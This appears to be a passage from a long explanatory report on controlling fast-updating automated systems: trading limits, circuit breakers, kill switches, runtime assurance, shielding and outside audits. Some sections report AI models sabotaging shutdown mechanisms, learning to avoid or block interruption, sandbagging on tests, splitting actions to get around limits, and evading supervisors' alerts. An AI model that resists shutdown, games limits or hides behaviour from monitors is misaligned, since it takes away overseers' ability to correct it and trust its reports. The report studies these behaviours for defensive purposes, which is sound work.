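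Engineers can avoid the shared count by dividing the budget among the servers beforehand. Ten servers with $100 each cannot spend more than $1,000 in total, and they don't need to communicate, though one may run out while another has money left. For a system that makes thousands of decisions per second, leaving some of the budget unused may be acceptable because the limit adds no delay.

### Limits on speed

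A rate limit gives people time to react. The EU's technical standards require trading systems to disable a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times, and only a designated member of staff can switch it back on. A low overall rate limit would make Tab useless, but engineers could limit rare, risky actions, such as suggestions that contain text formatted like a password. If the limit were ten a minute and a new checkpoint began to produce thousands, users would see ten in the first minute, and the blocked suggestions would be a clear alert.

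A limit should not grow with the activity it is meant to restrain. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an investment fund was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, found that the fund's algorithm was programmed to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the algorithm sold faster.

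### Hard and soft blocks

A *hard limit* is an automatic bound that neither the system nor its operator can override in the moment. ESMA calls such a limit on trading orders a hard block. Traders must not be able to lift it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly, and any change should involve risk and compliance staff. Traders also must not get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold and allows an override. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones.

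A firm that relies too much on warnings can fail to stop an error in time, as Citigroup did on 2 May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but the bank had no hard block to reject the whole order. The trader dismissed a pop-up alert without having to scroll through its warnings, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. Nordic share prices fell sharply. In response, ESMA began the review that led to its guidance.

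Approval fatigue further weakens such warnings. ESMA therefore recommends that overriding a soft block require effort, such as re-entering the order, and that repeated warnings trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading.

In a system that retrains itself, the limit has to be outside the model, where an update cannot change it. Even then, the model may learn to work around the limit. If only large refunds need approval, a customer-service agent rewarded for good ratings could learn to give several small ones instead, much as a trader might split a blocked order. A limit on each customer's total would prevent that. ESMA expects firms to record how often their limits trigger and to retest them after a major change in market conditions or any event that suggests they may have failed. For Tab, a steady rise in blocked suggestions from one checkpoint to the next would be evidence of drift,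 even if every block worked.

### Do automatic pauses help?

A *circuit breaker* pauses a system automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. People can then judge the problem while $r$ is zero. The pause will sometimes be a mistake, so its cost matters. If $p$ is the chance that the fault is real, $H$ the harm it would do while people investigate and $C$ the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when

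$$pH > C$$

Knight's fault cost about $100 million every ten minutes. If disconnecting for ten minutes had cost $1 million in lost business, Knight should have disconnected as soon as it saw more than a 1% chance of such a fault, long before its engineers understood the problem.

The flash crash offers some evidence that even a very short pause can work. US share indices were already down about 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. This is a single case, and the price might have stopped falling even without the pause. The causes of the crash also remain disputed.

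The pause also covered only one contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. A separate circuit breaker for the whole share market required a fall of at least 10% and never triggered. US regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for the whole market to 7%.

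The newer rules have had mixed results. The whole-market pause triggered four times in March 2020, and an industry working group that included the exchanges concluded that it worked as intended. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China did worse in January 2016 with a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that day.

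One explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, and so cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a mathematical model. China's two thresholds were so close together that the first pause probably acted as a warning to sell before the second. Together, the cases favour short pauses that break a feedback loop between machines, with thresholds far enough apart that one pause does not trigger the next.

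The magnet effect matters less for a tool like Tab, because programmers have no reason to accept suggestions faster when a pause is coming. Gaps between connected systems are a bigger concern. If a shop's fraud check pauses and the shop automatically sends payments through another provider with a weaker check, the pause only moves the problem to that provider.

Engineers also have to decide whether to pause the system's updates, its decisions or both. If they pause only Tab's updates, the faulty checkpoint stays in use, while the next update may still train on data from the fault if they pause only its suggestions. A circuit breaker for such a system should probably freeze updates whenever it pauses decisions, and keep updates frozen until a person has checked the data.

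### Kill switches and OpenAI's 35 seconds

A kill switch stops a system on command. In EU trading, it must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought. ESMA also expects a firm that outsources its trading algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

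OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) presents a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

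One strength of this design is that the stop does not depend on each researcher's program having its own stop function, as 日本時事新聞 points out. Another is that the system *fails closed* for research on frontier models: if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models produce no output until it is working again. If the system failed open, a fault that disabled the switch would leave the models running.

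The 35 seconds covers only $T_s$. With this switch, the September incident would still have lasted about 15 minutes even if staff had decided to stop the job as soon as they acknowledged the alert. The figure also does not apply to ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which run on a different, more centralised architecture with their own emergency procedures. Refusing further output does not undo an agent's earlier actions or, by itself, end a program the agent has already started. At Tab's pace, a system would make about 161,000 decisions in 35 seconds, so a switch of this speed could not replace limits that act on each decision.

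Some US politicians want to make kill switches compulsory. Stan reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while a rival bill would leave control of the switch with companies. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because companies run large models across many data centres designed to keep working when one fails, and may not control all of those data centres. A model whose parameters anyone can download is even harder to stop, because its developer cannot refuse requests from a central point.

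### Handing control to a simpler system

Sometimes a system cannot be switched off. An aircraft in flight, for example, always needs a controller. *Runtime assurance* handles such cases by keeping a simple, well-tested controller ready to take over from a complex one. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while a machine was running. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and also carries a simpler one based on the older 747's.

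A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple controller and a monitor. The complex controller normally makes the decisions. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from its current state, and switches to the simple controller before that stops being possible.

Take a warehouse robot that moves at up to 4 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

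$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{4^2}{2 \times 4} = 2 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the robot may travel another 0.4 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes once an obstacle is within 2.4 metres. If it braked only when the robot was 1 metre away, the robot could not stop in time, even if the brakes worked perfectly.

The safety argument holds however the complex controller works, so engineers could replace that controller every two hours without proving anything again. This makes it one of the few safeguards that rapid updates do not weaken. But the argument depends on the physical assumptions. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the robot needs 4.4 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 2.4 metres would brake too late to prevent a crash. A very cautious monitor would avoid that but might brake so often that the robot got little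 work done.

Software agents seldom have such a clear boundary, but an agent that edits a database can. As long as a recent, tested backup exists, engineers can recover from anything the agent does to the data, so a monitor could block deletions whenever the last backup was more than an hour old. There is no similar rule for when a conversation or a block of code becomes harmful.

### Shielding

A *shield* corrects individual actions and otherwise leaves the learning system in control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from a safety rule in temporal logic (the kind of language TRAC uses) and a rough model of how the environment responds. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the learner makes it.

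One of their examples, given here with simplified numbers, is a controller for a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither fill up completely nor run dry. People draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in. To avoid wearing out the valve, the controller must leave it in each position for at least three seconds.

If the valve opens, the level could rise by 2 litres per second for three seconds, or 6 litres in all. The shield therefore permits opening only below 94 litres. Opening at 95 litres would be safe for the next second, but the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close. Similarly, the level could fall by 3 litres after the valve closes, so the shield permits closing only above 3 litres. It also forces the valve shut at 98 litres and open at 1 litre. Between these limits, the learner can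 optimise for efficiency.

Like a Simplex monitor, the shield stays valid no matter how the learner changes, as long as its model of the environment is correct. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second, more than the model allows for, the shield would permit an overflow. Nobody has a comparable model of what programmers will do with a suggested line of code. A shield for Tab could enforce simple rules about the text, such as a ban on passwords, but could not guarantee that the resulting program was safe.

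### Systems that learn from being stopped

A system that trains on its own results may learn from each stop, block or correction, because these change its results. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, staff have to switch the robot off and carry it inside.

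Suppose a robot earns 10 for fetching a box from outside, 6 for sorting indoors, and nothing for a trip that staff interrupt to protect it from rain. If staff interrupt half its trips, going outside earns an average of 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid its most important job. If it could dodge the staff or block the switch they use to stop it, it would learn to do that from the same rewards.

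Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, the method that the pricing programs described earlier used, values an action by the reward $r$ plus the value of the *best* action available afterwards. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that *actually* follows:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action in that state, $Q$ is the learned value, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to future rewards, which we can set to 1. When the robot steps outside, its best next action is to fetch a box, worth 10. Q-learning values the step at 10 even if staff often force the robot to do something else. Sarsa averages over the times the robot fetches a box and the times staff force it back, which gives 5. Sorting is worth 6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa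 robot sorts instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa needs a small change to become safely interruptible: it must use the action it would have chosen if nobody had intervened.

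Policy gradient methods like Tab's learn from what happened, so in their plain form they have Sarsa's problem. Leaving interrupted tasks out of the training data does not solve it, because that amounts to giving them a reward of zero, as with Composer's invalid tool calls. A zero discourages a task that normally earns 10 and can make interruptions attractive where the usual result is negative. Giving the uninterrupted examples more weight is a better correction. If staff interrupt half of all trips, counting each completed trip twice restores the average of 10. This works only if the interrupted trips would have gone as well as the others, which is doubtful when people step in because something is going wrong.

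The theorem also covers only habits that a system learns through trial and error, not a system that understands it may be stopped and plans around that. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that several leading models of the time sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. The tests used an artificial setting where the models could reach the mechanism, and newer models may behave differently. The results are still a good reason to put the switch where the model cannot access it, as OpenAI has tried to do.

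### When stopping does harm

Tab can safely show nothing when it is stopped, but other systems have no such harmless off state. When a bank's fraud check stops, the bank must either approve every payment, including the fraudulent ones, or decline every payment and leave customers unable to pay. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other.

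A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side collision and began a standard manoeuvre to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in a traffic lane, so the general rule was reasonable. But if a fallback relies on the same perception as the main system, an error in that perception can make both fail.

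The fallback also needs enough capacity for the work it takes over. A bank that processes 1,000 payments per second cannot pass them to human reviewers, but it could use a fixed rule that approves small payments to shops the customer has used before and delays the rest. For agents, engineers can group related steps into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. Where this is impossible, for example because a sent email cannot be recalled, the agent should record each completed step so that a person can finish or reverse the work.

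Finally, the fallback has to work with the current system. A Tab checkpoint from last month may expect a different input format from the one the editor now sends. Similarly, Power Peg, which Knight had left unused on its servers for nine years, misread a flag that Knight had given a new meaning. Engineers can find such mismatches by regularly sending a small share of real traffic to the fallback, or by shadow running.

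## How can outsiders audit a system that keeps changing?

The company that runs a system usually also runs its monitors, release tests and limits. Customers and regulators have to trust the company's claim that these work, or send someone independent to check. A three-week audit of Tab at its 2025 pace would span 252 to 336 checkpoints. The version tested on the first morning would be out of service by the afternoon, so the final report would describe a model no longer in use.

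### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can examine one checkpoint, the process that produces and approves checkpoints, or a continuing stream of evidence from the running system.

| Object of audit | What the auditor can certify | How the certificate can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | This version passed these tests | The company may already have replaced it |
| The process | The company follows its rules for training, testing and releasing versions | The rules may let bad versions through |
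| A stream of evidence | Measured behaviour stayed within its limits up to a given hour | The fault may be one that nobody measures |

Testing a checkpoint gives the most direct evidence of how a model behaves, but no company could afford a thorough audit of every version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a basic audit of a frontier AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. A code-completion model should need less work, but even at $3,000 per audit, a hundredth of the lower figure, auditing Tab's 4,380 to 5,840 checkpoints a year would cost $13 million to $18 million.

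The auditor could instead test 60 checkpoints drawn at random from the year. If all 60 pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of faulty versions, so as many as 219 to 292 versions could still be faulty. The company would have to keep every checkpoint and publish its hash on release, because otherwise it could hand over a cleaned-up copy.

A company's process for updating a system usually outlasts any one version of it, so a finding about the process can stay true through thousands of updates. Before August 2012, a process auditor could have found that Knight Capital did not require a second person to check software installations, without knowing about the Power Peg code. But a company can also follow a bad rule. If the rule only limits how much worse each update may be than the one before, an auditor could confirm that every update complied even as small declines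 added up to a large one.

A system's use can also change while its paperwork stays in order. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach gives the example of a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them, a use that carries different legal risks. She proposes a "functional continuity review", a regular check that the system still shapes the same decision, at the same risk, as when the company approved it. She would also let material model updates reopen the approval. If a system updates a dozen times a day, someone first has to decide which updates are material.

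Process audits rest on the assumption that good processes lead to good systems, which is plausible but unproven. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method that examines the process through interviews and the results through data, models and test scores. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields.

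A stream of evidence, such as hourly test results, drift statistics and tamper-evident logs, can keep pace with the system. However, the operator usually produces it, and it covers only what somebody chose to measure. A sensible audit would probably review the process once or twice a year, follow the stream in between, and test random checkpoints to check that the stream is accurate.

### Matching reviews to the speed of change

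Brundage and colleagues propose a similar combination for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would review each safety or security claim as often as the thing it describes changes.

| When auditors review | What they review | Example for a system like Tab |
|---|---|---|
| Once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, release rules | Who may change the reward |
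| After an event | Training runs, releases, incidents | A leaked password |
| Continuously, with automated tools | Behaviour, configuration, drift | The share of suggestions that contain passwords |

The middle row is unworkable at Tab's pace, because auditors can't hold a review after every release when releases happen every two hours. They would have to treat routine checkpoints as part of the continuous stream and save event reviews for rarer changes, such as a new reward or a new source of training data.

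The proposal also includes *live certification*. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would count as material. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. A certificate that named one of Tab's checkpoints would lapse within about two hours. Tab's certificate could instead depend on an unchanged reward and release test, a password rate below a set limit, and a limit on total change from a fixed older version. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting to small changes.

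How much a certificate is worth also depends on how closely the auditors looked. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sampled areas, secret training runs |
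| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

A system that retrains itself every two hours needs level 3, where auditors monitor continuously and certificates are downgraded automatically. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. At level 2, auditors check that the model in service is the one they examined, which would almost never be true for Tab.

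### Audits as measurements of risk

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should estimate the risk that a running system violates a requirement, state how uncertain the estimate is, and keep updating it. Many audits instead end with a pass or a fail.

The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on fair hiring, treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. If a screening tool invites 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool appears to fail. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 62% to 91%, so the tool might well comply. With 5,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 72% and 78%, and the auditor could report a violation with much more confidence.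 For a system that keeps running, the auditor could use a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often anyone checks the results.

Statistics can't determine what the requirement should be. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different definition, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. Both analyses could be right about the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety has even fewer agreed definitions than fairness, so auditors often have nothing precise to measure against.

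An audit could count as a success if developers use its findings to produce a version that passes. Using the findings this way is risky when the system is updated quickly. If the auditor's test cases reach the training data, the next checkpoint may learn to pass them without meeting the requirement they test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on audit material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also include marked examples to detect later whether a model has trained on them.

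### Behaviour under test, access and independence

An operator may also cheat. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI company could likewise send an auditor's requests to a more cautious model. The model itself may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

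Auditors can check whether a system treats them differently by also sending similar requests from ordinary user accounts. Suppose 3,000 announced requests produce no leaked passwords and 3,000 unannounced ones produce 12. If the system treated both groups alike, the chance that all 12 leaks would fall in the unannounced group would be 1 in 4,096. The auditor should send both kinds of request over the same period, mixed together, because otherwise an update between the two groups could explain the difference. This method can detect an operator who treats auditors differently, but not a model that recognises tests from their content.

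Outsiders who can only send requests have *black-box access*, so they can't inspect the reward, the training data or the versions the company rejected. Companies hesitate to show more because they fear leaks, and Tab's logs would also contain customers' unpublished code. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, on monitored devices or in a secure computing environment. Such an environment should also stop the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that were not in production. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

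The audited company often chooses and pays the auditor, who may soften a report to win next year's contract. Making the fee independent of the result does not remove this incentive. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor could easily exceed that share. Many experts also own shares in the companies, so the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding any in the company they audit. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

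### What self-assessment achieved in trading

Trading firms have some experience with process audits. Under Article 9 of the EU technical standards RTS 6, firms that use trading algorithms must assess themselves every year and write a validation report. They review their algorithms and strategies, approval rules, plans for disruptions and overall compliance. Risk-management staff lead the work, internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. ESMA expects firms to explain, article by article, whether they comply with the standards. It also expects national supervisors to check how the assessments deal with AI.

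The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten principal trading firms of different sizes followed them. Principal trading firms trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested more data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly through meetings.

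Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many recorded what each one was meant to do and who could run it. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some also searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which would be useful for any company that makes frequent small updates. Others had outside auditors review their self-assessments, which often produced a list of improvements for the firm to make.

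The weaknesses were basic compared with the technology. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some firms had outdated policies or no clear written definition of a material change. At others, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some simulation tests were unsophisticated or seemed to omit many market conditions, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms poorly understood how those companies had developed them. The FCA gave every firm feedback and, where appropriate, required formal attestations to make sure the firm made progress.

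Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, so the duty seems to have had some effect. But after seven years of practice, an outside reader still found whole topics missing, which is a good reason not to rely on self-assessment alone. The newer review is weaker evidence about how the algorithms behave. The FCA describes no tests of its own on them and reports no error rates or losses, so readers can't tell whether firms with better procedures caused fewer disruptions. A system that updates every two hours also couldn't use the slow releases the review praises.

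### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. This could supply the ongoing evidence an auditor needs, but the provider gathers and judges the data, so this is not an outside audit. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body.

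The status of Article 72's monitoring duty is confusing because the 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the duty itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Until the postponed rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028, providers have little to measure compliance against. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

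A system already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A system that retrains every few hours might never undergo a single change large enough to count as significant, even if its small changes add up to a very different system.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of whether each of these developers has substantially complied with the Act's safety rules, which include following its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in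 each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit mainly examines the developer's processes. A developer must publish risk assessments when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. A long series of small updates could therefore avoid a new assessment. The auditor is allowed to see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can forbid copies and restrict note-taking, which would make it hard for anyone else to reproduce the findings. The audit rules also set no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

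The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It addresses only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

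Few fast decision systems fall under either law. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, is large enough for the Illinois law, but Cursor very probably used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model that must answer between keystrokes. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include code completion, share trading or shop pricing, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. The EU reviews the list every year and could add trading, and RTS 6 still applies to trading firms in the meantime. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. None of these laws requires an outside audit of Tab, or of a program that resets a shop's prices every minute.

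### Supervisors with automated tools

A yearly audit cannot stop a fault that does its harm in an hour. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event stops managing risk effectively when AI acts by itself, and that regulation should become active instead of reactive. Regulation assumes that the people in a firm can foresee and control what its systems do. With autonomous AI they often can't, and the relevant knowledge is scattered among the model's developer, the companies that adapt it and the firm that uses it.

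The gap between the FCA's two reviews, from February 2018 to August 2025, supports this argument. A system that updated at Tab's pace would have gone through 33,000 to 44,000 checkpoints in that time. But the argument applies less to faults in a firm's process. Outdated policies and untrained compliance teams can persist for years, so a slow review can still find them.

An active supervisor would need automated tools of its own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker of each company's policies, auditor and latest audit conclusions, and update it when any of these change. A supervisor could go further by collecting test results every hour, running its own drift detection and sending test requests from ordinary accounts. It could also compare firms. If several sellers' prices rose together, a supervisor with data from all of them could see that the rise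 began after one seller changed its software.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, already has some of the necessary powers. Under the 2026 amendments, it can inspect companies' premises, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to keep data and give access to their systems. These powers cover the largest online platforms and many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. They do not expressly require a company to supply a live feed.

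Automated supervision would bring its own errors. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. If a supervisor rents the same monitoring model that firms use, both may miss the same faults. If a company trained its system to avoid the supervisor's alerts, the number of alerts could also fall without the system behaving any better, so the supervisor would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

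False alarms would limit how much a supervisor could watch. Tracking 20 measures for each of 500 systems would require 10,000 monitors. If each monitor raised one false alarm a year, staff would receive about 27 a day, and no alarm could lead to a penalty without a fair hearing. An alarm could automatically trigger a request for logs or an order to preserve a checkpoint, while people decided whether the company had broken a rule.
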